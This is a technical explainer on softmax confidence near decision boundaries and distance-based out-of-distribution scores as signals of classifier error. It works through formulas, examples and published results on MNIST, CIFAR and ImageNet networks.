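# Softmax confidence near decision boundaries and distance-based out-of-distribution scores as signals of classifier uncertainty

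## What softmax confidence and distance scores measure

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as labeling an Android app "malicious" or "benign". Softmax confidence and distance-based scores help identify the predictions most likely to be wrong. Softmax confidence is the probability the classifier gives to its chosen class. It falls when an input is near a decision boundary, where the classifier's choice would change to another class. A distance-based score measures how far an input is from the training data, so it rises when the input resembles little in that data. Engineers can often compute both from an existing classifier without retraining it, and use them to decide which predictions to discard or send to a human expert.

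The choice between the two signals matters most when the data drift. Drift is change over time in the inputs a deployed classifier receives, or in how those inputs relate to their labels. Malware is a standard example. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, attribute its drift to adapting attackers, the ordinary evolution of harmless software, and fragile input features.

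An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different distribution than the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, distinguish covariate shift from semantic shift. A covariate shift changes how inputs look but leaves their labels valid, as when cartoons replace photographs of the same animals. A semantic shift introduces classes that the classifier has no label for, so any label it gives them is wrong.

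### From an input to a confidence

A neural classifier works in two stages. Most of the network converts the input into a vector h, the embedding, which in a small image network may have 512 entries. The last layer then gives every class c a raw score, the logit, by weighting those entries and adding them up:

z_c = w_c · h + b_c

Here w_c is a vector of weights and b_c a constant, and training sets both. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one. In the notation above, the formula that Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, start from gives class c the probability

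p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Softmax confidence, also called maximum softmax probability (MSP), is the largest of these p_c. Adding the same amount to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so softmax confidence depends only on the gaps between logits.

With two classes there is only one gap. Write m for the higher logit minus the lower one. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the exponential of the higher logit leaves

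confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the model's two highest logits are equal, so their gap m is 0 and the confidence is exactly 0.5. A gap of 2 gives a confidence of 0.88, and a gap of 6 gives 0.998. Beyond that the curve is almost flat. In single precision, the confidences at gaps of 20 and 30 both round to exactly 1, so they can't be ranked. Herzog and colleagues avoid this by computing uncertainty directly from the logits as 2 / (1 + exp(m)). This equals twice the difference between 1 and the confidence, but it still distinguishes inputs whose confidences round to 1.

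### How wide the band of low confidence is

The logit gap also has a geometric reading. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, derive the distance from an embedding to the boundary between two classes. For a two-class model it is

d = m / ‖w₁ − w₂‖

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. Turned round, m is the distance d multiplied by the length of the weight difference, and that length is a property of the trained network. Take an embedding at distance 0.5 from the boundary. If the weight difference has length 1, the confidence is 0.62. If it has length 10, the confidence at the same spot is 0.993.

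A two-class model's confidence is always lowest on the decision boundary, but the boundary alone doesn't determine how wide the low-confidence region is. Confidence is below 0.9 when the logit gap is below about 2.2. In the network with the shorter weight difference, this region extends 2.2 units to either side of the boundary, and in the other it extends only 0.22 units. Two networks with identical boundaries, and therefore identical predictions, can assign very different confidences to the same input.

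With more than two classes, the distance from an embedding to the region of another class c has no simple exact formula, because c must score higher than every other class in that region. Liu and Qin require only that c score higher than the currently predicted class. This gives a lower bound on the true distance, and they prove that the bound is exact for the nearest boundary. In their measurements, the estimate was off by less than 1.5 percent.

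With three or more classes, the confidence has no fixed value on a decision boundary. Logits of (2, 2, 0) put an input on the boundary between the first two classes with a confidence of 0.47, while logits of (2, 2, 2) give 0.33. An input off every boundary can also have lower confidence than one on a boundary. For example, logits of (2, 1.5, 1.5) favor the first class but give a confidence of only 0.45. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) describes softmax values as corresponding to distance from the decision boundary. This is exact for a two-class model with a linear last layer. For a model with a hundred classes it is a rule of thumb, because the confidence also depends on how much probability goes to the ninety-eight classes outside the top two.

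### The model's boundary and the true one

All of this follows from the formulas, but finding out whether a classifier's mistakes lie near its boundary requires data. The boundary in the formulas is the model's own, and the true boundary between the classes may lie elsewhere or may have moved since training.

Suppose a two-class model has its decision boundary at position 0 on a line, the difference between the two classes' weight vectors has length 1, and drift has moved the true boundary to 3. The model now misclassifies every input between 0 and 3. Its confidence is close to 0.5 for the errors next to 0 but 0.95 for those next to 3, well above the 0.62 for a correct prediction at −0.5. An analyst who reviews the least confident predictions first would catch some of the errors, but would also waste effort on correct predictions just below 0 and miss the errors near 3.

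Evidence that errors tend to have low confidence goes back to *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), which measured how well MSP alone separated the right and wrong test predictions of ordinary classifiers. The metric, failure AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. The failure AUROC was 0.97 on handwritten digits (MNIST), 0.93 on small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), 0.87 on the hundred-class version (CIFAR-100) and 0.82 for a classifier of film reviews.

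These results made MSP the standard baseline for later work. But they come from test data that resemble the training data, so they don't show how drift affects the ranking.

### Three common distance scores

Distance-based scores ignore the logits and work on the embedding. The simplest takes the average embedding of each class's training examples, the class mean μ_c, and finds the nearest one:

min over c of ‖h − μ_c‖

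CADE, a detector of drifting malware, uses a version of this score that adjusts for how widely each class is spread.

Plain distance treats all directions alike, although training embeddings usually vary more along some directions than along others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for that. Lee and colleagues compute the class means and a single covariance matrix Σ, which records how embeddings scatter around the mean of their own class, pooled over all classes. The squared distance is then

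min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

and they use its negative as a confidence score. Imagine two uncorrelated directions, one with a standard deviation of 2 and the other with 0.5. An embedding 2 units from its class mean along the wide direction is one standard deviation out and has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 1. The same 2 units along the narrow direction are four standard deviations, and the squared distance is 16.

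Inverting Σ is unstable when the embedding has more dimensions than a class has examples. In *MM++*, Hossain, Bhuian and colleagues (2026) handle this by blending the estimated matrix with a multiple of the identity matrix, using a formula to calculate the weights from the training data. They first scale every embedding to length 1, because modern networks produce embeddings of very different lengths, which distorts distances.

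Behind the Mahalanobis distance stands an assumption that each class forms a Gaussian cloud, the multidimensional bell curve. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test of normality on real embeddings, and the embeddings failed it. Their alternative makes no assumption about shape. It scales embeddings to length 1, sorts the training embeddings by their distance to the new one and reads off the distance to the k-th in the list:

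r_k = ‖u − u_(k)‖

Here u is the new embedding after scaling, and u_(k) is its k-th nearest training neighbour. The experiments used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100. Inputs are flagged as OOD if their scores fall beyond a threshold, which is set to accept a high share of familiar data, typically 95 percent.

Softmax confidence and distance scores can conflict. Suppose, for example, that a classifier's embeddings lie in a plane, with class means at (−2, 0) and (2, 0). The decision boundary is the vertical axis, and the difference between the two classes' weight vectors has length 2.

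| Embedding | Softmax confidence | Distance to nearest class mean |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), on a class mean | 0.98 | 0 |
| (0, 0), midway between the means | 0.50 | 2 |
| (2, 8), far away in the direction of the boundary | 0.98 | 8 |
| (9, 0), far away on the outer side of a class | above 0.9999 | 7 |

Moving an embedding parallel to the decision boundary doesn't change its softmax confidence, but can increase its distance from the class mean without limit. Moving it away from the boundary, past its class mean, increases both scores, even though higher confidence indicates a safer prediction and greater distance a more doubtful one. Lee and colleagues say they abandoned the softmax output because confidence can be high for abnormal inputs that lie far from the decision boundary.

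The effect is larger in realistic dimensions. *CORE* (2026) points out that logits capture only the component of an embedding that lines up with the classifier's weights. In a ten-class network with a 512-dimensional embedding, at most nine independent directions affect the softmax output. Moving an embedding any distance along the other directions, of which there are at least 503, leaves the confidence unchanged.

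Conversely, a distance score need not contain any information about which class the model prefers. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) reports that the score detected OOD inputs almost as well when the class labels were dropped and distance was measured from a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data. The score's success is therefore unlikely to depend on the classifier's confidence in any one class.

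### Failure detection and OOD detection

Most distance scores come from work on OOD detection, which means telling unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Failure detection means telling a classifier's wrong predictions from its right ones. A network trained on photographs may well label a cartoon of a cat correctly, and flagging the cartoon would then be right for OOD detection but wrong for failure detection. Conversely, a classifier may mislabel a badly scrawled digit that could be a 4 or a 9, even though the digit belongs to the training distribution. Both tasks should flag inputs from a new class, since these are unfamiliar and every prediction on them is wrong.

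Hendrycks and Gimpel tested MSP separately on detecting a classifier's errors and on detecting OOD inputs. For a network that labels parts of speech in newspaper text, MSP separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUROC of 0.96. It separated newspaper words from words in tweets with an AUROC of 0.80, and from words in weblogs, whose style is closer to newspapers, with only 0.61. For the film-review classifier, MSP was better at recognising customer reviews of other products (0.95) than at detecting the classifier's own errors (0.82). A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence about the other. Lee and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.94 for the basic Mahalanobis score and 0.90 for MSP, with a CIFAR-10 classifier and photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs. This is a gain in OOD detection, and it does not show how well either score would detect the classifier's mistakes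 on CIFAR-10 photographs.

Li and colleagues argue that neither score measures OOD status. Softmax confidence reflects how much higher one known label scores than the others, and a distance score reflects how unusual the embedding is. A network trained only to separate cars from trucks doesn't need to learn features that distinguish dogs from both, so an image of a dog can get an ordinary truck embedding and a confident label. This is a weaker objection to using softmax confidence to detect errors, because similar scores for two known labels are relevant to whether a prediction is wrong, whatever distribution the input came from.

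### Measuring how well a score ranks errors

Selective classification lets a classifier decline to predict on the inputs with the highest uncertainty scores. Coverage is the share of inputs on which it still predicts, and selective risk is the error rate among those predictions. Lowering coverage should lower the risk if errors tend to get high uncertainty scores. Geifman and colleagues ranked a CIFAR-100 classifier's predictions by MSP and found a risk of about 0.29 at full coverage and about 0.06 when the classifier declined the less confident half. With a perfect ranking of the same predictions, the classifier would decline all the errors first, and the risk would reach zero at a coverage of 0.71.

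The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. Even a perfect ranking has a positive AURC, because every error counts at full coverage. Geifman and colleagues therefore subtract the AURC of the perfect ranking and call the difference excess AURC (E-AURC). Lower values are better, and a perfect ranking scores zero.

For example, a classifier might make four predictions and get one wrong. If the error is the least confident prediction, the risk is 0 when the top one, two or three predictions are kept, and 1/4 when all four are kept. The average of these four risks is 0.0625, which is the area for a perfect ranking. If the error is the most confident prediction, the risks are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. Their average is 0.521, so the excess over the perfect ranking is 0.458.

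| Place of the error | Risk when keeping 1, 2, 3 and 4 predictions | AURC | E-AURC | Failure AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least confident | 0, 0, 0, 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0 | 1 |
| Third most confident | 0, 0, 0.33, 0.25 | 0.146 | 0.083 | 0.67 |
| Second most confident | 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25 | 0.271 | 0.208 | 0.33 |
| Most confident | 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25 | 0.521 | 0.458 | 0 |

As the error moves up the confidence ranking, the failure AUROC drops by the same amount, 1/3, at each step, while the E-AURC rises by 0.083, then 0.125, then 0.25. An error at the top is among the accepted predictions at every level of coverage, so it adds to the risk at every level. Herzog and colleagues chose E-AURC as their main measure because confident errors raise it the most, and a confident error never triggers a review.

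E-AURC depends on accuracy, which can distort comparisons between classifiers with different error rates. A random ranking has, on average, a selective risk equal to the overall error rate r at every coverage. Subtracting the approximate area that Geifman and colleagues give for the perfect ranking, r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r), gives a random ranking an E-AURC of −(1 − r) ln(1 − r). This is 0.049 at an error rate of 5 percent and 0.179 at 20 percent. Both rankings are uninformative and have a failure AUROC of 0.5, but the second has an E-AURC more than three times as high. Herzog and colleagues therefore warn against treating E-AURC as independent of accuracy. Comparing two scores on the same predictions of the same classifier avoids this problem, because the error rate and the perfect ranking are identical and any difference in E-AURC comes only from how the scores order the predictions.

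### Calibration and ranking

Neither measure depends on calibration, which is how well confidence values match the actual probability of being correct. A calibrated classifier gets 80 percent of its predictions with confidence 0.8 right. Calibration is usually measured by the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin.

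A classifier can be well calibrated and still have confidence scores that are useless for finding errors. If it is right 90 percent of the time and assigns a confidence of 0.9 to every prediction, its ECE is zero but its failure AUROC is 0.5. Confidence scores can also rank inputs usefully even when they are poor probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a digit classifier and got an average confidence of 91 percent, which is far too high as a probability that the noise shows a particular digit. Real digits tended to score higher, and MSP separated them from the noise with an AUROC of 0.90.

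The scale of the weights is also a matter of calibration, at least for two classes. Multiplying all logits by ten turns a confidence of 0.62 into 0.993, but it does the same for every input with the same gap between logits and doesn't change the order of predictions by confidence. Temperature scaling, the most common method of recalibration, also rescales the logits, dividing them all by a constant T. With three or more classes, rescaling can change the order slightly. For example, logits of (2, 1, 1) and (2, 2, −10) give confidences of 0.58 and 0.50 at T = 1, but 0.39 and 0.49 at T = 4.

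Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measured how much such reordering helps. They trained three image networks of different sizes on CIFAR-100 and compared plain MSP with several alternatives. Temperature scaling consistently reduced the ECE but left the E-AURC largely unchanged. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks reduced the E-AURC most, because averaging can rank a confident error lower, which rescaling seldom does.

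They also tested shifted data, using CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial corruptions of increasing severity and cancer images from a hospital system absent from the training set. As the corruptions became more severe, selective accuracy fell further below that of a perfect ranking, and it also fell short on the new hospital system's images. The predictions were ranked less well as well as being less accurate, and recalibrating the confidence values would have done little to restore the ranking.

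## Whether unfamiliar images land near a decision boundary

Softmax confidence can flag an unfamiliar input only if the network places it near a decision boundary. Ordinary training doesn't require this, because the loss depends only on the training data. Between 2018 and 2021, two theoretical papers showed that confidence can approach 1 far from the training data, while a third explained why networks still tend to give unfamiliar photographs lower confidence than familiar ones.

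### Scaling up the whole input

The case against softmax confidence is based on a theorem about networks that use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that multiplying almost any input by a large enough factor brings the network's confidence in some class arbitrarily close to 1.

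The proof follows an input x along a ray, the set of points ax for growing a. Each ReLU unit is either on or off at a given point. While no unit switches, the network only multiplies and adds, so the logits are an affine function of the input, a weighted sum plus a constant. The on/off patterns divide the input space into finitely many regions. These are convex, meaning that each contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, so a ray that has left a region can't re-enter it. The ray must therefore end up in one region and stay there. In that region

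logits(ax) = a · Vx + c

where the matrix V and the vector c no longer change. The gap between two logits grows in proportion to a, apart from a constant.

Suppose that a two-class network's ray enters its last region at a = 5, and that the logit gap there is 0.3a − 1.

| Factor a | Logit gap | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.993 |
| 40 | 11 | 0.99998 |

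The theorem requires that no two classes have identical rows in V, because the gap between their logits would then stay constant. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that breaks this condition. "Almost any" excludes inputs for which two classes tie for the fastest growth.

Temperature scaling doesn't solve the problem. With T = 4, the gap at a = 40 shrinks from 11 to 2.75 and the confidence falls to 0.94, but at a = 150 the rescaled gap is 11 again. A rule that declines low-confidence predictions would accept these inputs too.

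Softmax alone doesn't cause high confidence far from the training data. Hein and colleagues also analyzed radial basis function networks, whose logits are weighted sums of bell-shaped functions centered on the training points. Far from all of those points, every function is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and softmax gives each of the K classes a probability near 1/K. In a ReLU network, the logits instead keep growing with distance.

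They scaled up random noise images until the network's confidence reached 0.999. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Most of the scaled images were no longer valid because their pixel values exceeded the permitted range.

### Stretching a single feature

Multiplying every feature by the same factor is an unusual kind of drift. In *Know Your Limits* (2021), Ulmer and Cinà studied the case where one feature grows without limit and the others stay fixed, as when one measurement in a patient's record is extreme. The argument about the ray also applies here, because this path eventually stays in a single region.

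Ulmer and Cinà assume that the matrix V for that region has no zero entries, so that the growing feature affects every logit. They prove that the uncertainty score then converges to a fixed value. Past some point, doubling an input's distance barely changes its score. For a single network, they also assume that no two classes respond equally to the growing feature, and prove that the confidence then converges to 1.

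The theorem also covers ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks. If, as the input moves farther away, the confidence of three networks approaches 1 for class A and that of two others approaches 1 for class B, the average settles at 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. This prediction is uncertain, but it stays the same however much farther the input moves. If all five networks predicted the same class, the ensemble's confidence would also approach 1.

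An exception occurs when a decision boundary runs parallel to the axis of the growing feature. Stretching that feature then doesn't change the gap between the two classes, so an input near the boundary stays near it. If the boundary is slanted, stretching one feature eventually moves the input away. Ulmer and Cinà illustrated this with a synthetic dataset of two interlocking half-moons. About 6.3 percent of the points they plotted in one figure lay in a region whose matrix had a zero entry, so the exception was uncommon there.

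Neither theorem covers every modern network. Ulmer and Cinà leave open whether their result holds for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models. The argument also doesn't carry over directly to the many transformers that apply layer normalization just before the last layer. Layer normalization rescales each embedding to a standard spread, so the logits can't grow without limit. This caps confidence, though the cap may still be very close to 1.

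### How close to the boundary an input must fall

*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) begins with published results in which softmax confidence had an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.99 for OOD detection. If it carried no information about unfamiliarity, its AUROC should be 0.5. Methods designed to do better typically added only 0.01 to 0.05.

The "valid OOD region" is the set of embeddings with a higher uncertainty score than nearly all of the training data, for instance 95 percent. The score flags an OOD input at that threshold only if the input's embedding falls in this region. For a two-class softmax, the region is a strip around the decision boundary. With more classes, it is roughly a collection of such strips, with curved edges where boundaries meet.

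Suppose two equally common classes lie along a line, with means at −2 and 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The boundary is at 0, and 5 percent of the training data lie within 1.18 of it, so the valid OOD region runs from −1.18 to 1.18. An unfamiliar input at 5 is six standard deviations beyond the nearest class mean, but the classifier assigns it higher confidence than almost every training input. If the standard deviation were 1, more of the training data would lie near the boundary, and the region would shrink to about −0.4 to 0.4.

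For comparison, Pearce and colleagues fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the training embeddings, with as many components as classes, and used the negative logarithm of the estimated density as the uncertainty. This score resembles the Mahalanobis distance, but each Gaussian has its own shape. With this score, the valid OOD region is everything outside the training clusters, including the input at 5.

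The definition can be used to measure how many unfamiliar images land close enough to a boundary to fall in the valid OOD region. Hein and colleagues had reported how often unfamiliar images pass as familiar when the confidence threshold accepts 95 percent of familiar test images. Subtracting that rate from 1 gives the share in the valid OOD region, with test images used in place of training images.

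| Network trained on | Unfamiliar images | Mean confidence, familiar | Mean confidence, unfamiliar | Share in the valid OOD region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.99 | 0.65 | 88% |
| MNIST digits | Handwritten letters (EMNIST) | 0.99 | 0.82 | 63% |
| SVHN house numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 65% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN house numbers | 0.95 | 0.80 | 22% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 29% |
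| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 14% |

Unfamiliar images have lower average confidence than familiar ones in every row, so they tend to lie closer to the decision boundaries. But for the networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, most unfamiliar images still pass a confidence threshold set to accept 95 percent of familiar images. This isn't apparent from the AUROC, which is 0.85 for the CIFAR-10 network on house numbers even though 78 percent of the house numbers pass the threshold. The CIFAR-100 network misclassifies 32 percent of its own test images and has low confidence on many familiar ones, so its confidence on unfamiliar images can't be much lower.

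### Evenly spread weight vectors

Pearce and colleagues give two reasons why unfamiliar images tend towards the boundaries at all. One is the arrangement of the last layer's weight vectors. In what they call the optimal structure, these vectors have equal length, the constants b_c are zero, and every pair of vectors forms the same angle, whose cosine is

cos θ = −1 / (K − 1)

Each class forms a tight cluster in the direction of its own weight vector. The angle between any two of these directions is 120 degrees for three classes, about 96 for ten, and just over 90 for a hundred.

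They prove that this arrangement minimizes the usual training loss plus a penalty on large weights. The proof assumes equally common classes, Gaussian clusters and class means of equal length. Under similar assumptions, the arrangement also gives the largest valid OOD region when the region is approximated by straight strips. Intuitively, training pushes the classes as far apart as it can, which leaves empty space around the boundaries.

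Real networks come fairly close to this ideal. Pearce and colleagues examined small networks trained on digits, larger ones trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and one trained on ImageNet's thousand classes. The constants were small, the weight vectors had similar lengths, and the angles between them clustered around the predicted value. When there were many classes, related classes such as dog breeds had weight vectors that pointed in somewhat similar directions.

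Pearce and colleagues tested whether the arrangement matters by fixing the last layer's weights in several configurations and training the rest of the network. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network, with three MNIST digits as the classes and Fashion-MNIST as the OOD data. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Last-layer weights | Test accuracy | Cross-entropy loss | OOD detection AUROC |
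|---|---|---|---|
| Trained as usual | 99.5% | 0.011 | 0.986 |
| Frozen, optimal | 99.6% | 0.014 | 0.989 |
| Frozen, "sandwich" | 99.5% | 0.360 | 0.716 |
| Frozen, "stack" | 99.3% | 0.276 | 0.695 |
| Frozen, "lopsided" | 99.2% | 0.079 | 0.736 |

The accuracies differ by less than half a percentage point, but the AUROCs differ by almost 0.3. Pearce and colleagues had to change the "stack" weights gradually during training to keep it from failing, so the weights were not strictly frozen.

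A "sandwich" arrangement of weight vectors can give a less familiar embedding higher confidence. In a two-dimensional example, the weight vectors are (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The embedding (1, 0) points along the second vector and has a confidence of 0.665. The embedding (0.9, −0.44) has nearly the same length but doesn't point along any class's vector, so it represents a less familiar combination of features. Its confidence is higher, at 0.700, because turning away from the second vector in this direction lowers the third class's logit more than the second's. If the weight vectors were evenly spread, turning an embedding of length 1 away from its class's vector by the same angle would lower the confidence from 0.69 to 0.64.

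The experiment is convincing evidence that two classifiers with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how useful their confidence is. It doesn't completely isolate the effect of the geometry, because the bad arrangements also raised the cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the right class. A loss of 0.360 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.70 for the right digit, compared with 0.99 for ordinary training. When confidence on familiar digits is this low, it is harder to use it to separate them from clothing, wherever the clothing images land.

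### How a network filters unfamiliar images

Even with good weights, an unfamiliar input could land on the far side of a class, away from the decision boundary. Pearce and colleagues' other reason for expecting unfamiliar images to land near a boundary is a filtering effect. Training teaches the later layers to respond to features that distinguish the training classes. An unfamiliar image usually contains fewer of these features, which gives it a shorter embedding, or contains them in unusual combinations, which turns the embedding away from every class's weight vector.

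Leaving out the constant, a logit is the length of the weight vector times the length of the embedding times the cosine of the angle between them. Shortening the embedding shrinks every logit gap by the same factor, which lowers confidence as a higher temperature would. Pearce and colleagues prove for two classes, three classes and very many classes that turning the embedding away from the nearest weight vector also lowers confidence when the weights have the optimal structure.

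They combine the two effects in a simplified formula. For weight vectors of length 1 it gives

confidence ≈ 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−‖h‖ (1/(K − 1) + cos θ)))

where θ is the angle between the embedding h and the nearest weight vector. With ten classes, an embedding of length 8 and a cosine of 0.9 has a confidence of 0.997. Halving the length lowers it to 0.86, and reducing the cosine to 0.5 instead lowers it to 0.94. Both changes together give 0.56. The formula treats all the other classes as equally unlikely, so it can't describe an image that resembles two classes in particular.

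Pearce and colleagues found that, in networks trained on five image datasets, unfamiliar images tended to have shorter embeddings and smaller cosines than familiar ones. They also trained a network on digits reduced to 9 by 9 black-and-white pixels and fed it about 100 million random patterns. The patterns it classified with the highest confidence were noisy but contained recognizable traces of digits.

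Depth appears to strengthen the effect. Pearce and colleagues trained networks with different numbers of convolutional layers on MNIST, using Fashion-MNIST as the OOD data, and then swapped the two datasets. Accuracy soon stopped improving with depth, but OOD detection improved significantly in the deeper networks. Pearce and colleagues suggest that later layers respond to larger parts of an object, which unfamiliar images are less likely to contain.

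### Unbounded inputs and real images

The theorems and the experiments are compatible. For a given direction, a longer embedding means higher confidence, apart from the effect of the constants. Hein and colleagues study inputs whose embeddings grow as the inputs are scaled up. Pearce and colleagues study photographs with few of the learned features, which is why their embeddings are short. The dispute is about which of these better represents the unfamiliar data a classifier will receive.

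Two-dimensional illustrations favor the pessimistic view because the obvious way to create an outlier in a plane is to move a point outward, and a network with two input features has little to filter out. Pearce and colleagues argue that these illustrations mislead people about images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. They also question whether a digit with magnified pixel values should count as unfamiliar. Hein and colleagues had already acknowledged that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because it requires an unbounded input space.

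However, limiting pixel values to a fixed range doesn't by itself prevent high confidence. When Hein and colleagues clipped their scaled noise back to valid pixel values, the CIFAR-10 network gave 99.9 percent of the resulting images a confidence above 0.95. At the median scaling factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88 percent of the pixel values to the maximum, so such an image is mostly white with darker specks. They also searched for changes to noise images that would raise the confidence, altering each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average confidence reached 1.000, and the AUROC for telling these images from real CIFAR-10 photographs was 0.035, far worse than chance. Pearce and colleagues explicitly exclude such adversarial inputs from their conclusions.

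The answer can therefore depend on the kind of data. A blood test result or a sum of money may have no natural upper limit, and an extreme value is a realistic form of drift. A feature that records whether an app requests a certain permission is either 0 or 1, so it can't be scaled up. Ulmer and Cinà note that discrete features need a separate analysis. The evidence for filtering comes from images and doesn't show that a network trained on medical records or app permissions has a similar bias.

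### Extrapolation and overlapping embeddings

Softmax confidence still misses many unfamiliar images, and Pearce and colleagues tried to measure why. They distinguish the following causes:

- **Saturation:** many confidences round to exactly 1.
- **Extrapolation:** unfamiliar inputs land beyond the training clusters, where confidence is high.
- **Ambiguous training data:** some familiar inputs properly have low confidence, which shrinks the valid OOD region.
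- **Feature overlap:** familiar and unfamiliar inputs get the same embedding, so no score computed from the embedding can separate them.

They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on each of five datasets in turn and used the other four as OOD data, with five runs for each. To separate the causes of error, they compared the density score with the entropy of the softmax probabilities, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. They attributed the density score's improvement over entropy to extrapolation and ambiguity together, because both scores are computed from the same embedding. They attributed the density score's remaining errors to overlap. Saturation was not a factor in these networks.

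| Trained on | AUROC, softmax confidence | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, density | Loss from extrapolation and ambiguity | Loss from overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.963 | 0.963 | 0.995 | 0.032 | 0.005 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.874 | 0.887 | 0.985 | 0.097 | 0.015 |
| SVHN | 0.907 | 0.909 | 0.932 | 0.023 | 0.068 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.854 | 0.857 | 0.893 | 0.036 | 0.107 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.786 | 0.806 | 0.825 | 0.020 | 0.175 |
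| Mean | 0.877 | 0.884 | 0.926 | 0.042 | 0.074 |

The published table lists the overlap on CIFAR-10 as 0.7 percent, which is a misprint for 10.7 percent. The overlap and the density score add up to 100 percent, and the density score is 89.3 percent. Only 10.7 percent fits the published mean of 7.4 percent.

On average, overlap hurt performance more than extrapolation and ambiguity combined, which Pearce and colleagues say contradicts common intuition. But while overlap dominated for the three datasets of color photographs, extrapolation and ambiguity dominated for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. A distance or density score can add the most where extrapolation and ambiguity dominate, because it can't recover information that the embedding lacks.

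One network trained on three classes of clothing, including ankle boots, consistently gave handwritten digits embeddings like those of boots and classified them as boots with high confidence. The digits weren't far from the training clusters, so measuring distance would not have helped identify them as unfamiliar.

The split between causes is only as accurate as the density estimate. Pearce and colleagues tuned that estimate for high AUROC on the OOD task, which favors the density score and isn't possible for someone facing unknown drift. However, they count every remaining failure as overlap, including any that a better distance measure could fix. They also chose datasets with few ambiguous images, while Mukhoti and colleagues added ambiguous digits to theirs the same year.

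An experiment by Hein and colleagues offers some independent support. They retrained networks to have low confidence on noise images and on the nearby images where confidence was highest. For CIFAR-10, average confidence on noise fell from 0.825 to 0.100, the lowest possible value with ten classes. Confidence on house numbers also fell, from 0.80 to 0.26, but confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs stayed at 0.76. One would expect this if those photographs share features with the CIFAR-10 classes.

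Pre-training reduced the overlap. Pearce and colleagues took an EfficientNet-B1 pre-trained on ImageNet and trained it further on each of five datasets (satellite images, cancer tissue, pets, flowers and bean leaves), again using the other four as OOD data. To three decimals, the mean AUROC was 0.990 for softmax confidence, 0.995 for entropy and 1.000 for density, which means the density scores barely overlapped. But the network and the datasets also changed, and telling pets from satellite images is easier than telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, so the size of the improvement can't be credited to pre-training alone.

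### Later tests on larger networks

Later work measured distance to the boundary directly. Liu and Qin's 2023 detector averages an embedding's estimated distances to the boundaries of all the other classes, then divides by its distance from the mean training embedding. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025), a benchmark that includes this detector, explains the score by saying that familiar embeddings tend to lie farther from decision boundaries than OOD ones.

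Dividing an embedding's average distance from the decision boundaries by its distance from the mean embedding offsets the kind of growth that Hein and colleagues exploited. If the constants are zero and the mean embedding is at the origin, doubling an embedding doubles both distances, so the ratio stays the same. In this idealized case, the score also ignores the short length of unfamiliar embeddings, which Pearce and colleagues identified as a useful signal. Liu and Qin nevertheless found that the ratio separated familiar and OOD inputs better than the average distance alone.

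In 2025, Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, including modern transformers. They set thresholds to accept 95 percent of familiar images and averaged the results over several scores computed from the logits, including softmax confidence and entropy. The thresholds also accepted more than 60 percent of the OOD images, so larger networks and a thousand classes hadn't removed the weakness visible on CIFAR-10. Uncertainty on photographs of striped textures, one category of the OOD data, was indistinguishable from uncertainty on familiar images. Li and colleagues also found whole OOD classes that lay far from any decision boundary and had high confidence.

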